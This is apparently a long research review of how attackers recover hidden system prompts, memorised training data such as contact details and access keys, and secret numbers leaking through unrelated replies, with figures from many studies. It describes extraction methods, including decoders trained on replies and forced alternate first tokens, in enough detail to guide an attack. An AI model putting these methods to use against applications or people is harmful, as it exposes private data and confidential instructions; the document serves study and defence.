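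The design makes this hard to judge. The researchers based each planted prompt on the name, maker and principles, such as being helpful and honest, that the same model had given for itself in its output in the earlier experiment. A general self-description would therefore resemble the planted prompt even if the model revealed nothing. The researchers don't report how high such a description would score.

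This could change the percentages a lot. Suppose ordinary self-description alone would score 0.5. Only the part of the score above 0.5 would reflect the planted text, and that part falls from 0.219 to 0.176 with the simple instruction and to 0.087 with the detailed one. The reductions would be 20% and 60% instead of 6% and 18%. The true baseline could be higher or lower than 0.5. Without it, the test shows that a detailed instruction works better than a simple one on these models, but not how much of the prompt either protects.

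Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, found a much larger benefit for some models. Their attacks recovered between 29% and 80% of the prompts from GPT-4.1 without protection, depending on the attack and the set of prompts, and none with a protective instruction. With the instruction, the attacks still recovered between 65% and 75% from Gemma-2, a small open model from Google. Oddly, for each model and set of prompts, the success rates with the instruction are the same for all three attacks, to the last decimal.

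The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Das and colleagues counted a success only if the similarity was at least 0.9. None of the scores in JustAsk's test of protective instructions reached 0.9, even without protection, so by a similar standard all of them would count as failures. A study can therefore report zero successes even when applications reveal a good deal of their instructions. The bookshop's owner, who wants to protect one number and one address, would learn little from either measure.

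#### Random secrets

A random secret avoids most of these problems. Serpa and colleagues put a random string of 16 letters and digits into the system prompt and told the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to extract it. Only an exact match counted as a success. With 62 possible characters in each position, there are about $62^{16} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{28}$ such strings, so a model can't produce the right one by making up a plausible answer.

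Of the 363 models, 296 (82%) revealed the string, 50 had not revealed it by the time of the report, and the researchers had discarded 17. This shows that the text in the 296 models' replies came from the hidden prompt and was not invented, and that an explicit ban fails at least once on most of the models that OpenRouter offers.

A model counted towards the 82% if a single attack succeeded, however many others failed, so the figure isn't the chance that any given attack works. The models included many cheap and specialised ones, such as those for role-play, and each counted as much as a leading model. Serpa and colleagues also point out that the string had no meaning. A model might be less likely to reveal a home address or a password, but the experiment didn't test this.

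Zheng and colleagues had tried planting secrets such as access keys in an earlier version of their test, but dropped the idea because the secrets "proved impractical to extract". The papers don't explain why the other team found secrets so much easier to extract. The human guidance and the larger number of weaker models may have helped. A customer who can get a general description of the bookshop assistant's rules may not be able to get the supplier's address.

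#### Longer prompts and hidden output

Planted prompts are often short, while those of commercial products can run to thousands of tokens. Li and colleagues tested an existing attack on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from simple role descriptions of about 100 tokens to real product prompts of more than 4,000. The attack became less accurate as the prompts grew longer and more structured. Accuracy also fell when the application showed only the final answer, without the model's reasoning or tool calls, as many agents now do.

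The high rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on short prompts with full replies are therefore a poor guide to what the same queries would recover from a current agent. But attacks have also improved. Li and colleagues developed an attack that rebuilds a prompt section by section, and tested it on GPT-4o and on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. Its reconstructions matched the real prompts about 12% better on average than those of earlier methods, both on GPT-4o and on the agents.

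## Can outside users recover data a model was trained on?

Outside users can recover some training data. Researchers have recovered thousands of passages of training text from commercial chatbots, some with people's contact details, just by sending queries and reading the replies. Most of this text was already public, and the researchers mostly collected whatever a model happened to reproduce rather than looking for a particular person's data.

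### How a model memorises text

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in the training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the perfect solution to this task would be to memorise what followed every opening in the training data. Real models memorise only part of the data. Estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

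Repetition makes memorisation more likely because each copy of a text pushes the weights in the same direction. A model is also more likely to memorise text that follows distinctive wording. If an unusual heading only ever came before one phone number in the training data, the model has only one continuation to learn. By contrast, many different words can follow "I bought a book about", so none of them becomes very likely.

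To reproduce a long passage, a model has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will produce a particular 50-token passage with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 61%. Long verbatim copies therefore come mostly from passages the model has memorised very well.

A model can copy a secret from its context without having memorised it. But if the bookshop's supplier once posted the address on a web page that ended up in the training data, the address may also be stored in the model's weights. The model could then reveal it even after the owner deletes it from the system prompt, and any other application built on the same model might reveal it too.

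### What an attacker can learn

Training-data extraction recovers the text itself. For example, someone gives a model the first line of the supplier's old web page, and the model continues with the address.

Membership inference only tests whether a text was in the training set. For example, a novelist might check whether a model gives their unpublished manuscript an unusually high probability. The novelist already has the text, but a positive result would suggest that somebody had leaked it.

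Attribute inference is deducing facts about people from what they write. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) gives the example of a post that mentions a busy roundabout, the price of karak tea and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. A model can deduce that the writer probably lives in Qatar and is about 30. It can do this without having been trained on anything the person wrote, so deleting their data from the training set wouldn't prevent it.

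### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration on GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released to the public. They generated 600,000 samples of text and looked for those to which GPT-2 gave a surprisingly high probability, judged against measures such as a smaller model's probability or how far a compression program could shrink the text. They picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them on the web and checked the matches with OpenAI, which had the training data. This confirmed 604 memorised passages, of which 46 named people who weren't in the news and 16 gave contact details of private individuals.

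The attack used token probabilities, which many current services withhold, and it recovered only text from the public web. Recovering public text can still harm people, since a phone number that someone gave as a contact for a software project may appear in an unrelated conversation.

Carlini and colleagues also found a page in the training data that listed many web addresses, some hundreds of times, which let them test the effect of repetition. Given only the opening that these addresses shared, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every address they tested that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest version reproduced none.

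Chatbots can also leak training data, although they at first seemed much safer. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried a standard extraction method on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to long copies of web text, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat format. They then found an unusual input that made ChatGPT abandon its chat style and write like a model without safety training. With this input, it produced training data about 150 times as often. They collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages for $200 in fees, the longest over 4,000 characters.

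OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of text from public web datasets. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. They chose this limit by checking news articles written after the largest of these datasets were created. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. The comparison probably missed much of the memorised text. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, but only 70 had matches in their own collection.

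They also examined 15,000 outputs for personal information. Of those that seemed to contain some, 85.8% included details that also appeared in the web data, so the model hadn't invented them. These matches don't show that the phone numbers still worked. The researchers' access was realistic, since they paid for an ordinary account and saw only text.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November. Soon afterwards, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as violations of its terms. Business Today noted in early December that the written rules didn't specifically forbid them.

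The researchers argue in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* that blocking one input doesn't solve the problem, because the memorised text is still in the weights and a different input may bring it out. This turned out to be right. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

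### When a correct output is a guess

A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because some sentences are easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show that an earlier method can wrongly indicate memorisation. The method searches for a short input that makes a model output a chosen text, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. For Llama 2, a model from 2023, it found such an input for a famous quotation from an ice hockey player, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, which the model can't have seen.

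The remedy is to run the same procedure on similar text the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training ended and 5,000 from later entries. The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly.

| Length of the continuation | Correct, text in the training data | Correct, text never seen | Second rate as a share of the first |
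|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

A study that used only the first column would attribute all the short matches to memorisation, though prediction alone could account for about a quarter of them. At 50 tokens, the figure for unseen text comes from a single match, and that passage turned out to overlap with the training data. These results support the 50-token limit that Nasr and colleagues had used.

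Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. Let $W_1, \ldots, W_N$ be passages the model has never seen and $s$ the passage in question. Each gets a score, such as the probability that the model reproduces it. Then

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \geq \text{score}(s)\}}{N + 1}$$

is the share of all the scores, including that of $s$, that are at least as high as the score of $s$. For example, if 4 of 999 unseen passages score as high as the supplier's web page, $\hat{p}$ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Such a high score would be rare for a page the model hadn't seen. The test works only if the unseen passages resemble the candidate in source, format and length. A low score doesn't clear the model either, because a different input might still bring the text out.

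Some memorised text is also impractical to extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author. Judged by this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but an attacker with 100,000 queries per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word. Obtaining a passage of probability $p$ with 95% certainty takes about $3/p$ attempts. At the highest threshold they found for any book, $p = 10^{-21}$, those attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. They could measure such small probabilities only because they ran the model themselves.

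### Real and invented contact details

Makhlouf and colleagues compared four privacy attacks in May 2026. To test extraction, they used seven small open models whose training data included emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They sent each model 5,000 prompts at a time, read only the text of the replies, and checked every email address and phone number in them against the training data.

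With one set of prompts, GPT-Neo-1.3B generated an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which only 27 were in the training data. An earlier study with the same model and prompts had reported 245 addresses without checking whether they were in the training data.

Larger models leaked more real addresses. In the Pythia family, whose members differ only in size, the number per run rose from 6 at 160 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion when the prompts contained no real text. The share of address-like strings that were real also grew with size, from 0.3% for the smallest Pythia model to 4.1% for the 1.4-billion version and 7.5% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

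Repetition had a large effect too, but mainly for addresses that appeared dozens of times. The table combines all 63 runs.

| Times the address appears in the training data | Addresses | Recovered at least once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

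All the recovered addresses had belonged to someone, but that doesn't prove the models had memorised every one. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce a real address by combining a first name and a surname in the company's usual format. Some addresses in the original emails never reached the models because the dataset's creators had cleaned the text, so counting how many of those the models produced would have shown how often such guesses succeed. But guessing is unlikely to explain the steep rise with repetition, since the format should work about as well for an employee who is rarely mentioned.

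The researchers don't report testing whether any address or number still worked, and few of the company addresses can still work after Enron's collapse. The attacker's access was realistic, but the models were much smaller than current chatbots and had no safety training to get around. The pattern probably holds more widely, but the rates may differ.

The membership test in the same study checked whether a document was in the store that an application searches before it answers, like the bookshop's catalogue, rather than in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored from 0.58 to 0.90, depending on the set of documents. The researchers also varied the model, the search method and the style of the prompt, but most of these differences are hard to interpret because the score for their standard set-up ranges from 0.62 to 0.69 across six experiments. The attack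 also used a measure of the model's uncertainty, which normally requires token probabilities, and a set of documents that the attacker already knew to be in or out of the store.

In the attribute inference test, models had to deduce facts such as age and location from 525 invented conversations. Larger models in the same family tended to guess better, but size didn't reliably predict performance across families. For example, Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B. An outside user could realistically attempt this attack, since it needs only a chatbot and something the person wrote, but the people in the test were fictional and no real data leaked. The fourth attack, a backdoor, requires tampering with a model's training, which an outside user can't do.

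*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, April 2026) recovered personal details from current commercial models, but these were test data the researchers had placed in the context, not text memorised from training.

### Access keys

Programmers sometimes publish code with a secret access key still in it, and models train on public code. These keys are practically impossible to guess, like the random strings that Serpa and colleagues planted in system prompts, so they are a good test of memorisation. In September 2026, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues tried to recover such keys using only the text of the models' replies (*Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*).

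In the controlled part of the study, the researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on code containing keys for five online services, 100 for each. Asking for the most likely continuation recovered an average of 28 to 44 keys per hundred, depending on the model. Their method recovered 35 to 49. Results varied widely between services. From one model, their method recovered 62 of the 100 Google keys but only 6 of the OpenAI keys.

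The researchers could confirm every success because they knew which keys they had planted, but an attacker would have had trouble telling the real keys from the invented ones. When the code in the prompt stayed close to the original, an average of about 24% of the plausible Google key candidates were real, and about 2% of the OpenAI candidates. The models had also just been trained on these keys. A key that appears once among trillions of tokens would probably be much harder to recover.

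The researchers then tried three deployed systems, Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same access as any customer, and show six keys that these produced. Searches of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found all six, so it is very unlikely that the models invented them. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test whether the keys worked. The owners may have cancelled them, and a dummy key from a popular tutorial would also appear on GitHub. A system that could search the web might have looked a key up rather than memorised it. The account of this trial doesn't give the number of attempts, so the six keys don't show how often such an attack succeeds.

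### Removing duplicates and adding noise

Since repeated text leaks most, an obvious protection is to remove duplicates before training. This takes fairly little computation compared with training a large model, but it is less effective than the Enron figures might suggest. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data, but the page with the repeated web addresses remained because all the repetition was inside one document. Removing duplicate documents would also miss an email signature that appears in fifty different messages.

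Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on data with and without duplicates removed, generating a billion tokens from each. At 1.4 billion parameters, memorised text made up 0.58% of the deduplicated model's output and 0.45% of the ordinary model's. At 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 0.60% and 0.55%. Removing duplicates didn't reduce the total amount of memorised text in this test, though it may still have protected the passages that had been repeated. A stricter filter could look for shorter repeated passages, but it would also delete more harmless text, such as common quotations.

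Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. During training, the developer limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds random noise to each change. Suppose that $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ in a single record, and that $A$ is the training procedure. The guarantee is that for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(A(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

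A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without the supplier's web page would produce the address with a probability of one in a million. With $\varepsilon = 1$, and ignoring $\delta$, adding the page can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million.

Carlini and colleagues note that training with this guarantee takes longer and usually makes the model less accurate, especially on rare material. The loss of accuracy is hard to avoid because the training procedure handles a fact that appears in only one document in much the same way as a secret that appears in only one document.

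Deciding what counts as a record is also difficult. If each web page is one record, the guarantee weakens for an address that appears on several pages. If it appears on ten pages, the factor grows from $e$ to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the limit in the example rises from 2.7 in a million to about 2%. The developer could treat everything about one person as a single record, but text collected from the web rarely has labels showing who it is about.

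## Can a model give away a secret without stating it?

A model can refuse every request for a secret and still write replies that depend on the secret, even when they are about something else. In 2026, researchers recovered short hidden numbers from several commercial models by studying such replies. There is weaker evidence that hidden words and sentences can be recovered this way. How much leaks depends a lot on how freely the model can choose what to write.

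### How a secret affects unrelated text

Every token of a reply depends on the whole context, so a door code in the bookshop's system prompt slightly changes the token probabilities whatever the customer asks about. Some words in the context visibly change the reply. In an example from Northeastern University's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, GPT-4o was given a text that called a man a doctor and stopped before naming his favourite song. It filled in "Stayin' Alive", which first-aid courses use to teach the rhythm of chest compressions.

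Most effects are much smaller. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared the two versions' next-token probabilities later in the text (*Language Model Inversion*). The probabilities of likely tokens became almost the same again as the distance from the replaced word grew. The exact values still differed, mostly for tokens the model would hardly ever choose.

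The customer doesn't see these probabilities but can estimate the larger differences from many replies. Suppose the bookshop keeps a spare key in one of ten drawers, numbered 0 to 9. The system prompt gives the assistant the drawer's number and tells it to keep the number secret. A customer asks for random digits for a raffle. A model that ignored the secret would give each digit 10% of the time. The bookshop's assistant gives the secret digit only 5% of the time and each of the other nine about 10.6% of the time.

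At first, the customer thinks every drawer $s$ equally likely. After seeing the digits $d_1, \ldots, d_n$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s \mid d_1, \ldots, d_n) = \frac{P(s)\prod_i P(d_i \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\prod_i P(d_i \mid s')}$$

Each time a digit appears, its odds of being the secret, compared with any other digit, shrink by a factor of 0.05/0.1056, or about 0.47. One reply says very little. If the assistant gives a 3, the probability of drawer 3 falls from 10% to 5%. But the factors multiply:

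| Digits seen | Times 3 appeared | Times each other digit appeared | Probability that the secret is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 or 11 | 87% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 or 22 | 99.7% |

Real counts would be less tidy, and a customer might by chance suspect the wrong drawer for a while. The calculation also assumes that the model picks each digit independently, which may not be true within a single long list.

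The customer could do the same calculation if the assistant gave the secret digit too often. The replies leak nothing only if their probabilities are the same for every possible secret. The smaller the differences in those probabilities, the more replies an attacker needs to work out the secret.

### Hidden numbers in commercial models

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues looked for this effect in eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number in the system prompt and told the model never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The attacker saw only the text of the replies.

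The researchers first asked for the secret directly, in five ways for each of four numbers. None of the 160 replies revealed it. The researchers then asked for things unrelated to the secret, such as lists of random numbers, made-up tables and short texts.

The researchers trained small language models as decoders to work out the secret from the replies. An attacker can do the same because anyone can open an account with the provider, give the same commercial model made-up secrets and use its replies as training examples. In the standard set-up, the researchers used 1,000 made-up secrets for each model and length, collected ten replies to each request and kept a tenth of the secrets for testing. A decoder does much the same job as the customer with the raffle digits, but it must learn from examples how the replies vary with the secret.

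| Length of the secret | Best results | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100% on six models, 99% on Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% on GPT-5.4 nano | 10% |
| 2 digits | 100% of whole numbers on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% of whole numbers on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of single digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

These figures are for the request and decoder that worked best for each model and length. Picking the best of many raises a score somewhat, but it can't turn a chance of 1 in 10,000 into 82%. All the two-digit numbers in the test had also appeared in training, which is fair because an attacker can try out all 100 values in advance. Hardly any of the four-digit numbers had, so the decoders must have learned something general about how the secret affects the replies.

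The 82% depended on a method that adapted later requests to the digits it had already inferred. With fixed requests, the rate on Claude Opus 4.6 was 44%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, adapting the requests lowered the rate from 44% to 23%.

#### Where the attack failed

Neither requests for open-ended text nor short conversations revealed anything detectable about two-digit secrets on any model. The leaks came mainly from requests for many numbers of the same length as the secret. With eight-digit secrets, the decoders mostly recovered the leading digits. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they got the first digit right every time but did much worse on the other digits.

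GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted better than the other models. Fairoze and colleagues write that neither exceeded chance at four digits or more. Their figures for eight digits don't quite fit this for Grok, because they put every model except GPT-5.4 nano above 30% for the first digit, where chance is 10%.

The attacker must also know the length of the secret, because a decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The system prompt must name the particular value to protect, because the decoder can't recover a secret when the model is only told to be discreet in general. The attacker doesn't need the exact wording of the system prompt but does need to know which model the application uses. Collecting the training replies from Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $134 for two-digit secrets and about $5,000 for four-digit secrets with the adaptive method. The attacker pays this once and can then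 use the decoder against any application built on that model.

#### Facts about a user

The researchers then tested whether routine writing reveals what an assistant has stored about its user. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote texts such as a work email with a random selection of facts from one user's profile in its context. For each of 15 facts, the attacker had to decide whether it had been there. The score was

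$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{present}) - P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{absent})$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. A trained decoder scored 0.319. A language model that simply looked for open mentions of the fact scored 0.058.

The decoder answered "yes" for 63.8% of the facts that were present and 31.9% of those that were absent, so an attacker who relied on it for any one fact would often be wrong. When the researchers held the decoder to the other model's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it found 14.0% of the present facts, compared with 8.2% for the other model.

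The gap between 0.319 and 0.058 doesn't cleanly measure unstated leaks either, because some of the emails mentioned facts openly and the decoder may just have been better at detecting them. One printed example is better evidence. The email is about productivity at work and doesn't discuss adoption, yet the decoder correctly detected that the context had included the titles of two books on adoption that the user had read. But the attacker had to have that fact in mind already and train a decoder to look for it.

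In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues recovered complete, made-up Social Security numbers (nine-digit US identifiers) from test assistants running on two of the models.

Other researchers have found similar leaks. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, a conference paper from earlier in 2026, describes an attack that uses only harmless questions and a weaker model as a stand-in for the target. It reports success rates of up to 80% on models that handle images as well as text.

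### Leaking by avoidance

The assistant in the raffle example gives its secret away by trying not to say it. Fairoze and colleagues think the same thing happens in real models, and call it suppression. They measure it as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the secret turns up among the $N$-digit numbers the model writes, and $10^{-N}$ is how often it would turn up by chance. A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it does so at the chance rate. The bookshop's assistant, which gives its secret digit half as often as it should, scores 0.5.

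The best evidence for this explanation comes from contexts with several numbers of the same length, only one of them secret. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder recovered the protected two-digit number 38% of the time and the unprotected ones 0.7% of the time, close to the 1% expected by chance. Results on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were similar. So the leak depends on the instruction to protect the number, not just on the number's presence in the context.

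Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secrets more also leaked them more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that hardly do. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secrets less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked them more.

Avoiding one exact number also can't explain the eight-digit results. There are 100 million such numbers, so a short list would almost never include the secret even if the model ignored it, and the attacker learns nothing from its absence. The decoder could still recover the first digit, so the secret must affect a much wider range of numbers, perhaps all those that start the same way.

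A test on OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, suggests a second source of leaks. A two-digit secret has 100 possible values, or 6.64 bits of uncertainty (one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities). After the decoder read the finished model's replies, 1.37 bits remained, compared with 2.91 bits for the base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Fairoze and colleagues emphasise that later training increased the leak, but the decoder could already remove more than half of the uncertainty before the model learned to obey a secrecy instruction. A base model may well leak more simply, by repeating numbers from its context.

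*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept a model has been told to suppress remains readable in its internal activity. The trace is weaker than when the text mentions the concept normally, but far stronger than when the concept is absent. This suggests why models can't simply ignore a secret. A model needs some record of what to avoid, and that record can influence whatever else it writes.

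### Four-digit PINs in open models

In a November study, *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much more access. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told it not to reveal the PIN and asked it for lists of ten random even numbers. The attacker had a copy of the model and knew the prompt's wording exactly or almost exactly.

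This attacker doesn't need to train a decoder. They can insert each candidate PIN $s$ into the prompt $c(s)$ and calculate how likely the model would have been to write the lists they saw:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid c(s), y^{(i)}_{<t}\big)$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th list and $T_i$ is its length in tokens. The best guess $\hat{s}$ is the PIN that makes the lists most likely. This calculation is similar to the customer's sum with the drawers, but it uses probabilities calculated from the model itself.

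To rule out plain copying, the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, its digits in another order or a number one digit different. Each PIN had 10,000 possible values, and the attack recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly from about 20 remaining lists per PIN. With so few PINs, the true rate of exact recovery could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. The right PIN was among the top five guesses for 36 of the 50.

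The method did poorly on other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Both models still leaked some information. When the attacker only had to match a single list to one of six known PINs or to no PIN, the success rates were 59% and 44%, against 14% by chance. Both models were worse than Qwen at reading Qwen's lists, so a customer who doesn't have Qwen's weights can't simply use another model to read them.

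### Do stricter instructions help?

The studies seem to disagree about whether the bookshop's owner should write a sterner warning. On Claude Opus 4.6, replacing a one-line instruction with a long confidentiality policy raised the share of digits recovered from 5.4% to 64.3%. On Qwen3-8B, stricter wording lowered the attacker's success from 79.2% to 44.0%. The tests behind these figures have little in common:

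| | Fairoze and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model | Qwen3-8B, a small open model |
| What the attacker has | The text of replies, and a decoder trained under a different wording | The text, the weights and roughly the prompt |
| What the stricter wording adds | A long list of ways in which the model must not disclose the value | Orders to keep the PIN from affecting the numbers, to act as if there were none, or to expect an audit |
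| Measure | Digits recovered from a two-digit secret (chance 10%) | Lists matched to one of four PINs or to no PIN (chance 20%) |

The decoder could account for part of the rise on Claude Opus 4.6. Fairoze and colleagues trained the decoder only on replies written under a medium-length instruction, so a low score under the one-line instruction could mean that the replies leaked in a way it wasn't trained to detect. But a mismatch between the training and test instructions should lower the score, so it can't explain the rise from 43.3% under the medium-length instruction to 64.3% under the long policy. The long policy therefore seems to have made this model leak more.

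GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern as Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording, with 66% to 71% of the digits recovered. Each wording had only ten test secrets, so small differences mean little.

The results are probably opposite because Claude Opus 4.6 starts below the chance rate of writing its secret and Qwen3-8B starts above it. Claude wrote its secret at about 37% of the chance rate. Qwen wrote the PIN in about 2% of its lists, while a model that ignored the PIN would do so in at most 0.2%. Qwen's result isn't unusual, since *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that telling models not to mention a word made them more likely to write it. If an instruction makes a model less likely to write its secret, it would bring Qwen closer to the chance rate and move Claude further from it.

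The same model can give away a secret word by hinting at it or by avoiding it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked them for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with that word, so chance was 50%. When GPT-5.4 had no instruction to keep the word secret, the guesser was right 99% of the time. An instruction not to reveal the word lowered this to 42%, and a stronger instruction to avoid anything associated with the word lowered it to 9%. The story still reveals nearly as much at 9% as at 99%, because an attacker who knows about the avoidance can choose the other story and be right 91% of the time. The weaker instruction protected the word best because it kept the guesser closest to chance.

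This explanation has gaps. Qwen still wrote the PIN in 2–4% of its lists under the stricter wordings, so reduced copying doesn't explain why the attack was less successful. Telling a model to act as if there were no PIN also differs from forbidding it to disclose one, and might work better on Claude too. Separating the effect of the model from that of the wording would require testing both sets of instructions on both models with the same measure.

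### Earlier work with token probabilities

Earlier studies also recovered hidden text from a model's output, but most of their methods needed token probabilities. Morris and colleagues named the problem language model inversion. They trained a model on more than two million prompts to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities of the next token. For Llama-2 7B, an open model of the time, it recovered 27% of test prompts exactly. Many of the other reconstructions had the right topic and structure but the wrong names, such as a question about Salinger in place of one about Steinbeck.

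When they trained a similar model on the text of replies instead, it recovered no prompt exactly. Text-only attacks on hidden numbers do better mainly because there are far fewer possible answers. Fairoze's decoders chose among 100 or 10,000 numbers, while there is no comparable list of all possible prompts. The attacker could also pick requests that brought out the differences between the numbers.

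Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, got more out of the probabilities. A model calculates them from an internal list of numbers $h$ whose length $D$ is usually a few thousand. Each token $i$ has a fixed list $w_i$ of the same length, and

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

About $D$ of these ratios therefore contain all the information in the full set of probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this is roughly 4,600 values instead of 100,277. The smaller representation let the researchers use the probabilities at many steps of a reply instead of one. The exact recovery rate for Llama 2 Chat rose from 23% to 51%, and on a set of coding prompts it rose from 17% to 60%.

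Much of this gain comes from replies that echo the prompt, so these replies are related to the prompt, unlike the raffle digits. Hidden system prompts were also much harder to recover than users' questions. The score for matching tokens, which combines how many the method found with how many of its guesses were right, was between 34% and 38% for system prompts and 89% for ordinary instructions. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) found in *GPT, But Backwards* that the difficulty depends more on the length of the hidden text than on the size of the model. Even with access to the model's internals, their method recovered natural text of at most 17 tokens.

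A model that refuses to reveal private text may also reveal it if made to start its reply differently. Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting the Shadows*, asked models to repeat private documents from their context. When the most likely first word began a refusal, a less likely one sometimes began the document itself. By continuing from these less likely words, they recovered complete sets of planted personal details from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 53% of cases, compared with 1% for ordinary requests with similar effort. On GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 24% to 58%. A filter on incoming messages could catch these direct requests for information, but it would struggle to catch a request for raffle numbers.

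These methods have become harder to use on commercial services, which now show at most a few probabilities. Both Morris and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues point out that a service may still reveal probabilities indirectly if it lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. The attack by Fairoze and colleagues doesn't depend on any such feature.

### From numbers to ordinary text

Short random numbers are close to ideal for an attacker because all the candidates can be listed. A request for random numbers also leaves the model free to write almost anything, so even a slight influence can determine what it picks. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers between 1 and 10 instead, Qwen wrote nearly the same list every time, and the attack did no better than chance.

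Models also leak secret words more when they have more freedom in what they write. In the experiment by Holtzman and West, no story contained the secret word, but a model told to keep "violin" secret described a stringed instrument and its bow. When the models were told not to reveal the word, the guesser picked the right story between 64% and 79% of the time for five of seven models. When the guesser had to name the exact word within 20 guesses, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in one of 30 with GPT-5.4. Short jokes leaked nothing, and Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Most models' five-paragraph essays, which are almost as long as the stories but follow a fixed plan, leaked little or nothing.

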